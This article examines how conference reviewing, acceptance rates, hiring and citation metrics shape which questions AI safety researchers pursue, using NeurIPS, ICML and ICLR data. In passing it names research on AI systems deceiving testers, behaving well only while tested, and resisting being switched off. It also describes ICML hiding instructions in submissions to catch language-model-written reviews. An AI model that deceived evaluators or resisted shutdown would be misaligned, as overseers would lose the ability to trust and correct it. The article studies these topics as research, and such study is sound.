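# How publication and career incentives affect what AI safety researchers work on

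## What the concern is and how machine learning research is published

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Some of its researchers entered the field because they fear catastrophes as severe as human extinction. They also need degrees, jobs and grants. In machine learning, the branch of computing that builds AI systems by training them on data, the people who award these pay close attention to how many papers a candidate has, where they appeared and how often other researchers cite them. The concern is that researchers who want to prevent a catastrophe end up working on questions that earn papers and citations instead of the questions they think matter most.

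Researchers in the field use its terms loosely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Safety research in the wide sense touches all three, from online scams to the labour market. Catastrophic-risk questions are a narrower set about how AI could cause mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control, and how to prevent it. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Alignment research and research on catastrophic risk overlap only partly. For example, getting a chatbot to keep to the format a customer asked for is alignment work, but it has little bearing on extinction. A study of whether AI models help novices build biological weapons does bear on catastrophe, but the worry in that case is that the model will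 do exactly what its user intends.

Two recent papers show how differently reviewers may have to judge safety work. VLMGuard is a method for building detectors of malicious prompts to vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text. It is among the journal papers that NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, chose for presentation this December. Even a reviewer who has never thought about AI risk knows to check how many malicious prompts such a detector catches, how often it raises false alarms, and whether it beats the state of the art, meaning the best published score on the same test. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), by contrast, analyzes what control is and what exactly people would lose if they lost it. It claims, among other things, that humans could lose control without any AI gaining it, because enough disruption would cause the loss on its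 own. No benchmark (a standard test with a score) can settle that claim. A reviewer has to follow the argument and decide whether its distinctions are good, and two competent reviewers may well disagree.

VLMGuard is legible work, whose quality machine learning researchers outside AI safety can judge quickly, usually from experiments, benchmarks or proofs. The paper on control is conceptual research, which defines problems or argues about future systems without a decisive experiment or proof. Legible work can also address major risks. For example, an experiment on whether a present-day model deceives its testers is legible and bears directly on loss of control.

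### From preprint to conference

Most influential papers in general machine learning appear at the field's three main peer-reviewed conferences: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

Authors usually make a paper public before a conference has judged it, by posting a preprint, a copy that has not been peer reviewed, most often on the repository arXiv. The conferences allow this. NeurIPS (2026), in its main-track handbook, lets authors post under their own names while the submitted version stays anonymous, and tells reviewers not to look for the preprint. Posting early also puts a date on an idea, which matters when several groups may be pursuing the same result. Adam Gleave of the research non-profit FAR.AI says in Transformer's *The perils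 of AI safety's insularity* that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter by the time of the conference. Acceptance still gives authors a verdict that a hiring committee can use without reading the paper, which a preprint does not.

NeurIPS 2026 took more than four months to decide which papers to accept. Authors had to submit anonymous papers, with at most nine pages of main text, by 6 May. Reviewers, who are mostly researchers in the same field and often have their own papers under review, read the submissions between 29 May and 25 June. Authors saw the reviews on 22 July and had until 27 July to write a rebuttal of up to 10,000 characters to each one. They could report new results but could not upload a revised paper. For a week they discussed the paper with its reviewers and its area chair, the researcher who oversees the reviewing of a batch of papers. The reviewers and the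 area chair continued the discussion for another week without the authors. The area chair weighed the reviews in a written summary, and decisions went out on 24 September, for a conference that runs from 6 to 13 December in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris.

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each accept about a quarter of submissions. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 5,290 acceptances from 21,575 valid submissions to the main track, or 24.5%. ICML (2026) accepted 6,552 of 24,661, or 26.6%, and ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 of 19,525, or 27.4%. The ICLR total includes 5,042 submissions that their authors withdrew, many of them presumably after discouraging reviews. Among the papers that stayed in until a decision, ICLR accepted 39%.

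Researchers usually resubmit rejected papers. The main conferences fall at different times of the year, so the next deadline is soon, and *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) criticizes the lack of any real penalty for resubmitting a rejected paper repeatedly. Authors must, however, submit to one venue at a time. NeurIPS forbids them to send work that is under review there to another archival venue, meaning one that counts as formal publication. A paper that needs three rounds can therefore take a year or more, and in each round the authors have reason to rewrite it to address whatever the previous reviewers disliked.

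Conferences have recently begun to limit submissions. According to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), ICLR 2027 allows each author at most 20 submissions and also restricts authors who have never published at a major venue, citing a shortage of qualified reviewers. The limit of 20 will affect few safety researchers. The restriction on newcomers could matter more to them, because people who come to safety from philosophy, or straight from a first fellowship, are likely to have no earlier paper at a major venue.

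### Why conferences outrank journals and workshops

In most sciences, researchers aim to publish in journals and use conferences to discuss their work. Computing researchers have instead favored conference publication for decades. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which advises North American universities on the field, explained why in a 1999 memo, *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*. Conference papers reached print in seven months, compared with one to two years for journal articles, and received four or five reviews rather than two or three. Researchers also presented them in person to their peers, and the best conferences were generally more selective than the best journals. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), also published by the CRA, still rates conference publication "on par with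 or preferred to journals".

The journal track that includes VLMGuard reflects the same ranking. It brings 88 papers already accepted by journals to NeurIPS so that more people see them.

Workshops rank below both. A workshop is a short meeting on a single theme, attached to a conference, and its organisers choose the papers themselves. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals. The suggested submission deadline for papers was 29 August, and organisers had to give their decisions by 29 September, which left about a month for review. Many workshops are non-archival, which means that a paper presented there does not count as published and its authors may still submit it to a main conference. That makes workshops a good place to try out unusual ideas, but workshop papers do little for a job application.

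Some safety researchers consider even the fast routes slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that the quickest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. People who expect human-level AI within a few years have a reason to skip the conferences regardless of how reviewers would treat their topic.

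### Where safety research is done

Safety researchers work in three main settings, and a conference paper is worth something different in each.

Universities in principle give researchers the most freedom to choose a question, but they have the least money. The publication Transformer estimates that the average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, and no university can train a model as large as those the AI companies build. A student who wants to stay in academia needs publications that other academics respect.

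AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have the computing power and the newest models. They also decide what their employees may publish. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched drafts for unflattering implications, and that people avoided projects they did not expect to be cleared for publication.

The remaining setting is non-profits, such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, and independent researchers who live on grants. Most of their money comes from donors worried about advanced AI, many with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with a given sum. The largest funder Transformer names is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has put more than $205 million into the area since January 2024 and is also Transformer's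 main funder. Newcomers often enter through a safety training program, a funded fellowship that pairs them with a mentor for a research project. Applications to MATS, the best-known program, have risen about twentyfold in three years. Researchers in this setting post much of their work on the safety forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where readers comment within days and there is no formal peer review.

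Publishing at conferences is slightly harder for people outside institutions than for professors. An author without an institutional email address can wait up to two weeks for an account on the submission site that NeurIPS uses, and at least one author of every accepted paper has to register for the conference in person.

Some researchers move between the three settings. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center and then joined a US government centre for AI standards. Government bodies fit none of the three settings, though *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) includes one, the UK AI Security Institute, among the organisations whose papers represent safety research. Universities also do a sizeable share of the research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared papers from a set of academic institutions and a set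 of companies from January 2020 to March 2025, dividing the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. It credits the universities with 438 papers on safety and reliability and the companies with 255. Those papers made up 14% of the universities' research on generative AI and 20% of the companies'. "Safety and reliability" is a much wider category than catastrophic risk, and the comparison leaves out the non-profits.

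### The concern as four claims

The concern is better treated as a series of connected claims, since someone could accept one and reject the next, though people often voice it as a single complaint about academia.

1. Rewards favour legible work over conceptual research.
2. Researchers respond to those rewards, or the rewards decide which researchers stay.
3. The questions that the field studies change as a result.
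4. The change loses something important.

One can study whether reviewers, employers and funders reward legible work without knowing researchers' motives. Some of the rewards are based on crude measures such as the h-index, which is the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Ten papers with ten citations apiece give an h-index of 10, whatever the papers are about. If conceptual research got into the main conferences and gathered citations as easily as experiments do, this step in the argument for concern would fail.

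Even if publication and career rewards favor some topics over others, researchers might ignore them, out of conviction or because they already have a secure job. The field could also change without any individual switching topics. If students who like running experiments get faculty posts and those who like arguing about future systems do not, the professors could be mostly experimentalists ten years later. This is a selection effect, a change in a field's makeup that happens because some people stay and others leave. Asking the remaining professors whether career pressure had altered their choice of topic would not reveal the effect, because they could honestly say no.

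When career incentives do change what individuals work on, the quantity of interest is topic shift, the gap between what a researcher works on and what the same researcher would choose if careers did not depend on it. Topic shift is hard to measure because that second choice is hypothetical. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 at the venues it covered, but paper counts like these do not measure topic shift. The rise could have happened with none, if the new authors are doing what they always wanted to do, or with a great deal, if hundreds of them would rather be writing about something else.

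Calling topic shift a loss is a value judgement that needs its own defence. When reviewers push a researcher from a vague question to a testable one, for example, the shift may leave the world better off. To show a loss, one has to argue that the abandoned questions mattered, that the researcher had a fair chance of making progress on them, and that nobody else took them up.

The kind of change also matters. A doctoral student who wants to know whether a future AI system might behave well during testing in order to pursue other goals later may drop the question and build a detector for malicious prompts, which is a change of topic. She may instead run the experiment she had planned but present it as a study of how models behave when test conditions differ from real use. That changes the framing, though the research itself may be much the same. Or she may leave the field for a job in finance.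 Each choice lowers a count of conference abstracts that mention deceptive AI by one. To find out which she made, someone would have to read her paper, if there is one, and ask her.

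## What conference reviewers reward

The reviewer instructions that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR publish only mildly favour legible work. All three conferences tell reviewers that a submission can deserve acceptance without a new method or a record score. How reviewers apply those instructions is harder to establish, but the evidence points more strongly towards a preference for new algorithms and better scores.

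### The review form

On the NeurIPS 2026 review form, reviewers first summarise the paper in terms that its authors would accept, then discuss its strengths and weaknesses. They rate its quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). Quality depends on whether the methods are sound and the evidence supports the claims. Clarity depends on whether an expert could reproduce the results from the text. Significance depends on whether other people are likely to use the work or build on it, and originality depends on whether it offers new insight. Reviewers also ask the authors a few questions, ideally saying which answers would change the reviewers' minds. They finish with an overall score from 1 to 6 and a rating of their own confidence.

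ICML's form is nearly identical, but uses "soundness" and "presentation" in place of "quality" and "clarity". ICLR tells its reviewers to answer four questions before making a recommendation: what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated, whether the results support the claims, and how much the work adds to what the community knows.

NeurIPS and ICML both state in their rules that originality does not require an entirely new method, and that new insight from evaluating existing methods is "equally valuable". Under ICLR's rules, a lack of state-of-the-art results is not in itself grounds for rejection.

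Other parts of the review forms suit conceptual research less well. ICML reviewers consider whether a paper advances "understanding, capabilities, or practice in machine learning". An analysis of what people would lose if they lost control of AI would advance understanding, but arguably not of machine learning. The overall rating scale is a bigger obstacle. At NeurIPS, a score of 5 ("accept") requires "good-to-excellent evaluation". The scale gives only one example of a weakness that makes a technically solid paper borderline, which is "limited evaluation". A reviewer who takes evaluation to mean experiments will struggle to score a paper that has none.

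NeurIPS made a helpful change to its review rules in 2026. Under the *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025), reviewers were to apply the four criteria in the same way to every paper. Authors now choose one of five contribution types (General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility, or Negative Results), and NeurIPS gives reviewers separate guidance for each. Neither authors nor reviewers can change the type after submission.

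### Where practice departs from the rules

The NeurIPS organizers warn area chairs in their handbook that "unfashionable subjects should be treated fairly but often aren't", which favors mainstream approaches. They ask area chairs to correct for this, and remind them that a new approach cannot match the state of the art at first and that some good papers need little computation.

The ICLR guide reprints two old reviews as models for new reviewers. The favourable reviewer writes that the paper "could be a significant algorithmic contribution". The other recommends rejection, partly because the paper gives neither a theoretical nor a practical justification for its algorithm. Both papers proposed algorithms, so the reviewers were right to judge them that way. But the guide has no example of how to review an evaluation study or a conceptual argument.

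In *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) think that most reviewers try to follow the guidelines, but that significance and novelty are harder to judge than whether one accuracy figure is higher than another. Predictive performance has therefore become "an easily measurable stand-in" for a paper's worth. Researchers who have to publish regularly respond by choosing projects that are unlikely to fail. They also rarely re-implement and compare existing methods, because a new method has a much better chance of acceptance.

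This is mostly argument rather than measurement. Karl and colleagues only conjecture that interesting ideas go unpursued, and they admit to having had some of their own papers rejected for uncompetitive results. They have firmer evidence that high scores can mislead, from a 2021 review of machine learning models for detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course. Roberts and colleagues found 2,212 relevant studies, examined the 62 most promising in detail, and judged none of the models clinically useful.

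*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, analyzes 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, half from 2008–09 and half from 2018–19. The researchers recorded line by line what each paper's authors presented as good about their work, and identified 59 values. The most common were performance, generalization, quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work and novelty. Only 15% of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed its potential for harm.

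The study shows what authors thought worth advertising in successful papers. The sample contains no rejected papers, so it cannot show what reviewers turned down, and the papers' high citation counts reflect the choices of readers, not reviewers. The newest papers are from 2019. NeurIPS and ICML now ask reviewers whether authors have adequately addressed negative effects on society, so a sample from 2026 would probably contain more discussion of harm. But reviewers can still answer yes for a paper that aims only to improve a benchmark score.

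### Safety work that fits badly

At NeurIPS, the natural paper type for conceptual research is Concept & Feasibility, which is meant for ideas too large to validate in one paper. Authors may support their claims partly by conceptual argument, but the support has to be strong, and reviewers expect some evaluation that indicates the idea's wider importance. NeurIPS also sets a high bar for significance and originality here, and leaves partly supported ideas to workshops. *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, for example, would have to convince reviewers without any results that a set of distinctions could change how people do machine learning.

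Researchers with a conceptual argument would fare much better if they could turn it into mathematics. Under the guidance, reviewers of Theory papers may not penalise a lack of experiments, and a rigorous new definition or framework counts as a significant contribution. Some safety researchers have taken this route. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models whether an AI system would let people switch it off as a small game between a human and a robot, and a general AI conference published it. This route is not available for conceptual questions that nobody yet knows how to formalise.

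Written reviewing rules now support careful evaluation that introduces no new algorithm. NeurIPS has a separate track for evaluations and datasets, where papers need not beat any baseline and can earn credit for originality by exposing how systems fail. Opinion among safety researchers has been mixed. In a 2022 online discussion about academic careers, one complained that machine learning put too much emphasis on an "algorithmic contribution" and so undervalued careful evaluation and the study of failures in existing systems. The researcher also thought computer science too dismissive of speculative and conceptual research, but had often heard that one "cannot publish" on some topic and had rarely found it true. Authors of unfamiliar work had to explain the idea more fully and justify their claims better, which the researcher considered a good exercise. This one person's experience suggests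 that reviewers make such papers harder to write but not impossible to publish, though people who tried and gave up might describe it differently.

Reviewers reward some negative results more than others. Karl and colleagues define a negative result as a failure to show that a method predicts significantly better than existing methods on relevant problems. They say that failures of existing methods are easier to publish than failures of new ones. A team that shows how a widely used safeguard breaks therefore has a good chance of publishing. A team that invents a lie detector for language models and finds that it does not work has a much poorer chance, though a company about to rely on a similar detector would want to know. The Negative Results type at NeurIPS will help only some of these teams, because they must analyse why the method failed, and the failure must contradict a widely held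 belief. If most researchers already doubted that the lie detector would work, the paper falls short on originality.

Threat models of future systems probably fit conference review criteria worst. A threat model sets out how a harm could come about, including what the system can do, what it would be trying to do, and which safeguards it would have to get past. When the system does not exist yet, authors cannot demonstrate the problem. The sample negative review in the ICLR guide criticises a paper for never clearly showing that the problem it set out to solve exists. That complaint is fair for a proposed improvement to a learning algorithm, but it would rule out the whole subject of AI systems ten years from now. Submitting such a paper under the Use-Inspired type would not help, because that type requires a need that people outside the conference already have.

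The same reviewer also objected that the paper relied on a workshop paper whose conference version ICLR had rejected, and wrote, "that is not work to build upon". Much of the writing on future threats is on the safety forums, where no reviewer has judged it, so an author who builds on it has to defend its assumptions from the beginning, within nine pages.

### How consistent the decisions are

Reviewers disagree a great deal about which papers to accept. In 2014 the NeurIPS program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 papers, about a tenth of the submissions, to two separate committees without telling the reviewers which papers these were. The committees reached different decisions on 26% of them. Because the conference accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions, that amounted to one committee rejecting 57% of the papers the other accepted. If both had chosen papers at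 random at the same acceptance rate, the figure would have been 77.5%.

Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, when NeurIPS received about five times as many submissions. Two committees reviewed the same 882 papers and disagreed on 23% of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if NeurIPS had run the process again with different reviewers. Growth had therefore not made decisions noticeably more random. Beygelzimer and colleagues also concluded that making the conference more selective would make its decisions more arbitrary.

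Random disagreement among reviewers does not by itself hurt unusual papers and can even help them, since a paper that most reviewers would dislike will sometimes reach the few who admire it. But it changes which projects make sense for someone who needs a publication. Suppose a student can spend a year either on four modest papers, each with a 25% chance of acceptance, or on one ambitious paper with a 40% chance. If the decisions are independent, the modest papers give her a 68% chance of at least one acceptance. Her extra care on the ambitious paper doesn't raise its chance enough to make up the difference, because so much depends on who reviews it.

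Unusual papers may also divide reviewers more often, which leaves the decision to the area chair. Reviewers may also give them lower scores, as evaluators in other sciences have done with highly novel grant proposals. Neither NeurIPS experiment shows whether this happens to safety papers, because neither compared topics.

### What a lower acceptance rate costs

Suppose that reviewers do mark unusual papers down, so that a conventional paper has a 25% chance of acceptance each time it is submitted, roughly the overall rate at the main conferences, and an unusual one has a 15% chance. If each round is independent, the conventional paper has about a 58% chance of getting in within three rounds (1 − 0.75³), and the unusual paper about 39% (1 − 0.85³). The cumulative chance of acceptance passes 50% in the third round for the conventional paper and in the fifth for the unusual one.

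If conference dates stay about the same, those two extra rounds add about a year to the time the unusual paper takes to reach even odds. This year, ICML's deadline was 28 January and its decisions came on 30 April, in time for the NeurIPS deadline on 6 May. NeurIPS announced its decisions on 24 September, but ICLR had closed to new papers on 16 September. Authors could not submit to both, so those who waited for the NeurIPS decision missed ICLR, and the next main conference open to them was ICML in January. On this schedule, a paper first submitted to ICML in January 2026 gets its third decision after 15 months and its fifth after 27. Authors who withdraw from NeurIPS as soon as they see poor reviews in July can make the ICLR deadline and fit in three rounds a year, which cuts the difference to about eight months.

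The 15% is invented, because the main conferences do not report a separate acceptance rate for conceptual research. Real rounds are not independent either. Authors improve a paper between submissions, which raises its chances, while a feature that every committee dislikes keeps its chances low. But acceptance rates do differ this much between other groups. In a post about its submission rules for 2027, ICLR says that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author who was qualified to review for the conference. Among papers that went to full review, those submissions were accepted at about half the rate of papers with an author on the program committee. Many of these submissions were poor, so the gap does not prove prejudice. A philosopher writing a first machine learning paper would fall into this group.

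### AI-written papers and reviews

Reviewers now have less time for papers that need careful reading. ICLR gathered 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers for its 2026 conference, an average of more than four each. AI tools have added to the load by making papers easier to produce. ICLR's organisers describe "paper-shaped objects" whose authors can neither understand nor check the main claims. They also found many submissions that cited nonexistent publications, and they rejected every paper in which they confirmed an invented reference.

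Reviewers also use language models. ICLR ran two AI-text detectors over all its 2026 reviews and alerted area chairs to those that both detectors flagged as entirely machine-written. ICML's *LLM Policy* set up two regimes, one that bans reviewers from using language models and one that lets them use the models to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to judge the paper. According to *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, the conference tried to catch violations by hiding instructions in the submitted files that would make a language model insert particular phrases into its review. NeurIPS ran an experiment that randomized whether a reviewer worked on a given paper alone, with a language model to use freely, or with a language model and guidance on how to use it.

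In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) model how authors and reviewers might adapt to each other under this pressure. Authors in the model choose between acceptance-oriented research, planned around what reviewers are likely to reward, and exploratory research, whose reception is less certain. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and proxy assessment, which relies on signs of merit that are easy to check. People can follow any of these strategies with or without AI.

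Let *x* be the share of authors who do acceptance-oriented research and *y* the share of reviews that use proxies. An author's gain from choosing acceptance-oriented over exploratory research is α + β*y*, where α is the gain when every review is careful, accounting for the resources the work requires and its chance of acceptance, and β is how much the gain grows as proxy reviews become more common. A reviewer's gain from using proxies is γ + κ*x*, where γ is the value of the time saved minus the value the reviewer places on getting the decision right, and κ is positive if acceptance-oriented papers add to the workload. Each strategy spreads when its gain over the alternative is positive.

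When α and γ are negative but α + β and γ + κ are positive, authors do better with exploratory research if reviews are careful, and reviewers do better with careful reviewing if most authors explore. Authors start to prefer acceptance-oriented work once the share of reviews based on proxies, *y*, exceeds −α/β. Reviewers start to prefer proxies once the share of authors doing acceptance-oriented work, *x*, exceeds −γ/κ. For example, the first threshold is 40% if α = −2 and β = 5, and the second is 50% if γ = −1 and κ = 2. A community below both thresholds moves towards exploration and careful review, while one above both moves towards acceptance-oriented work and reviewing by proxy. If it is above only one, the outcome depends on where it starts and whether authors or reviewers adapt faster.

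The bad outcome is hard to escape because nobody gains by changing their behavior alone. An author who returns to exploratory work gets fewer papers accepted, and a reviewer who returns to careful checking does more work for little reward. The conference keeps accepting papers at its usual rate, so the problem doesn't show up in publication counts.

Liu and colleagues do not estimate any of these quantities from conference data, and they offer the model as a warning about a mechanism rather than a forecast. Whether κ is positive depends partly on policy. ICLR limits submissions to keep weak papers from using up reviewers' time, and if this works, κ falls.

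The model's exploratory research includes many risky experiments, but conceptual papers are the most vulnerable to proxy assessment. A hurried reviewer can get some impression of an experimental paper from its results table, but an argument about future AI systems has no equivalent. Language models may not make up for the missing attention. Liu and colleagues cite Shin and colleagues (2025), who found that off-the-shelf models focus on technical validity and overlook novelty compared with human experts. They also cite a study by Machado (2026) of 139 Austrian grant proposals, in which human evaluators tended to select the proposals that people had rated more novel, while OpenAI's GPT-4o did not. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, so newer ones may do better.

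## How papers and citations decide careers

Conference papers help at every stage of a machine learning career. Letters of recommendation can matter even more, especially early on. A researcher's own citations count for little until later. A student who wants to study how a future AI system might escape human control must first get into a doctoral program, find an adviser and win internships. She may then take a postdoc, a temporary research post, before looking for a long-term research job at a company or a university. If she chooses a university, it will decide some years later whether to give her tenure, which would make her hard to dismiss.

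### Doctoral admission

Admission committees try to predict who will become a good researcher. Dettmers (2018), who had been admitted to Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and three other universities, ranked letters from respected professors as the best evidence and publications as the next best. Committees mostly ignored an applicant's citations, because recent papers have had little time to collect any. An unusually creative paper did not help much, because a single one might be luck.

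Dettmers estimated the odds of admission to one top program. Applicants from the two best undergraduate universities had a 38% chance if they had one to three papers, a strong letter and personal connections to the faculty. Applicants whose university was neither in the top 20 nor the best in its country had about a 5% chance, even with connections, more than four papers and two strong letters. Dettmers had firm figures for universities and papers but had to make assumptions about letters and connections. The estimates are eight years old, and Dettmers already saw "publication inflation" then, with each paper worth less as more applicants had papers.

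Citations affect doctoral admission through the people who write recommendation letters. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), an analysis of doctoral applications to one university, lists the highest h-index among an applicant's recommenders as one of the predictors of admission. A student whose only research experience is at a small safety non-profit may therefore be at a disadvantage if her mentor there has few citations, however good her work was.

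### The adviser's influence on the topic

Doctoral students usually work on whatever their adviser works on, which is usually what the adviser has grants for. Some government grants tie the work closely to a particular project. But some advisers, even in top departments, meet a student for only an hour a month, which can leave her free to choose her own questions if her funding allows it.

Advisers also want their students to publish, because universities judge professors partly by how well their students do. An adviser who thinks a question about future AI is important may still encourage a student to start with a project that will produce a paper in her second year.

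Few professors could supervise her on her preferred topic. Luo (2025), in *ICLR Points*, counted the equivalent of about 1,717 machine learning professors at 646 universities, with anyone who publishes in several areas counted as a fraction in each. *Whose Safety?* found that 6.4% of accepted papers in 2025 were on safety. If professors split their effort in the same proportion, there would be the equivalent of about 110 safety professors worldwide. This estimate is crude, but the number working on catastrophic risk must be smaller, because the 6.4% also includes papers on many other safety topics.

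### Internships and company jobs

Papers help students get internships, though the evidence for this is mostly professional experience. In *Why I chose OpenAI over academia*, Zellers called papers "the coin of the realm" and said professors need them partly to help students land internships. Zellers had just turned down several faculty offers, and thought counting papers discouraged costly, risky projects that might take a student years.

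The evidence on permanent company jobs is much better. ICLR publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so researchers can compare authors whose papers got similar scores but different decisions. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. They gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones, so that the two groups matched on average in review scores, age, education and previous jobs. They compared how many in each group moved to Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM.

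Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of these six firms by 4.4 percentage points over the next three years. For students and postdocs, the average gain was 5.7 points, and it reached 9.4 points by the third year. The accepted papers may still have been slightly better, since their average review score was 0.38 points higher on a ten-point scale even after the reweighting, and area chairs may have noticed merits not reflected in the scores. Without reweighting, acceptance was still associated with a gain of 2.4 points, about half the rate at which rejected authors moved.

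These results suggest that one rejection does limited damage. With the invented acceptance rates used earlier (25% for a conventional paper and 15% for an unusual one), a student who chose the unusual topic for her first submission would reduce her chance of a job at one of the six firms by about 0.6 percentage points (10% of 5.7). The loss grows if she makes the same choice for every paper in her doctorate.

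The study does not establish what is rewarded at the AI companies that matter most to safety researchers. Its six firms include Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, and its career data end in 2023. Miserocchi and colleagues also did not separate safety papers from others.

### Postdocs and faculty posts

New computer science PhDs have become less likely to get tenure-track posts and more likely to join one of the six big firms. Miserocchi and colleagues matched the publication and job records of about 150,000 computer science researchers. Of those who finished a doctorate in 2005, 26% had a tenure-track post three years later and 5% worked for one of the six firms. For those who finished in 2020, the figures were 15% and 11%.

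People who published more AI papers before graduating were more likely to get a job at one of the six firms and less likely to get a tenure-track post. This may be because companies hire many of them, rather than because computer science departments dislike AI papers. In the ICLR comparison, having a paper accepted raised women's chance of being on the tenure track one to two years later by about seven percentage points, but had no positive effect for men.

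Candidates who reach faculty interviews have published a lot. In 2022, doctoral students who went on to become professors at top universities typically had at least eight papers at the main conferences by graduation, and often about ten. The median student at a top department had led only two papers at top conferences.

Luo studied 57 people who gave job talks at top-30 computer science departments in 2024–2025. To compare research areas, Luo defined one "ICLR point" as the average faculty effort behind one paper at the main machine learning conferences. An algorithms paper was worth about three points because algorithms research had about three times as many professors per paper as machine learning. The median AI candidate had 11.7 points in total and 5.1 from papers on which they were first author, usually the person who did most of the work. That is roughly five first-author papers. These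 figures describe people who were invited to interview, and Luo did not report who was hired.

*Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks* (2016) points out that a postdoc gives a candidate more time to reach such numbers. Postdocs have also become more common. In 2024, 33% of new assistant professors had done one, compared with 15% in 2018, according to *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), which attributes part of the rise to a shortage of faculty posts. A study of 45,572 researchers across all academic fields, reported in Physics Magazine, found that 41% of postdocs left academia, and that those who published more as postdocs than they had as students were more likely to stay. A postdoc may therefore be the worst time for a researcher to spend three years on one difficult question.

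### Tenure and the official advice

Official hiring advice is much more favorable to slow, unusual work than you would expect from the publication counts. *Incentivizing Quality and Impact*, which Friedman and Schneider wrote for the Computing Research Association, recommended that hiring committees judge candidates by their best one or two publications, and tenure committees by the best three to five. Friedman and Schneider drew on interviews with more than 75 heads of academic and industrial research units. They also warned that page limits discourage papers that synthesize or reframe existing research, as much conceptual research on AI risk does.

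The association's 2025 guidance keeps this emphasis on quality. In it, Amato and colleagues count new insights and frameworks as scholarly contributions alongside experiments and engineering. They suggest getting about three letters from outside experts for a hiring decision and four or five for a promotion, and showing those experts a few representative works. In a shorter guide, they add that doctoral students in some areas of computing publish two or three papers in total, while those in other areas publish several a year. Some departments use this advice. Swarthmore College's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines*, for example, have the department send the shorter guide to the college's tenure committee.

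But a professional association's advice isn't binding, and committees have practical reasons to count papers. Amato and colleagues concede that researchers now publish more than their peers may be able to evaluate, which leads to more counting. *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016) found that computer scientists' publication rates had risen over 45 years and were higher in more prestigious departments. A young professor who followed the advice and wrote three excellent papers would be relying on her committee and letter writers to follow it too.

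### Citations and the size of a topic

Citations matter more by the time a researcher is considered for tenure, because committees want evidence that other researchers have used the candidate's work. The simplest measure is the total number of citations. The h-index combines citations with the number of papers. A researcher whose five papers have 30, 12, 5, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4, because four of them have at least four citations each, but she does not have five with at least five. If her most cited paper had 3,000 citations instead of 30, her h-index would still be 4. The index therefore favors people who publish steadily over people with one very influential paper.

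Citation counts and the h-index both depend on how many people work on a topic. If 1% of later papers on a topic cite a researcher's paper, it gets 50 citations when 5,000 papers follow and 2 when 200 follow. Ten such papers would give her an h-index of 10 on the large topic and 2 on the small one, even if colleagues on both topics thought equally highly of her work.

But a large topic has more papers competing for citations. Suppose each new paper cites ten earlier papers on its topic. If 5,000 new papers follow 1,000 old ones, the old papers receive 50 citations each on average. If 200 new papers follow 40 old ones, the average is also 50. In this example, the average depends on the topic's growth rate, not its size. Size does limit the maximum, since a paper can receive at most 200 citations from 200 later papers. An ambitious researcher would therefore want to join a topic shortly before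 it becomes popular.

Comparisons between conferences have the same problem. A venue's h5-index is the h-index of its papers from the past five years. Luo notes that NeurIPS had an h5-index of 337 in 2025. STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computation, had 57. This difference doesn't mean that a typical NeurIPS paper is six times as important as a typical STOC paper.

Citations in machine learning are also very concentrated. By 2022, the top 1% of papers published at twelve large conferences in 2016 had received 52.7% of all citations to that year's papers, and the bottom half had received 2.8%. Among 26,381 researchers who had led at least one paper at a top conference between 2016 and 2020, the top 1% had 35.5% of the citations to the papers the group had led. Differences in how many papers they wrote were far too small to explain this. These figures are now dated, but high citation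 counts are still uncommon. *ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis* found that 14.6% of the papers it covered, from 2013 to 2025, had at least 100 citations.

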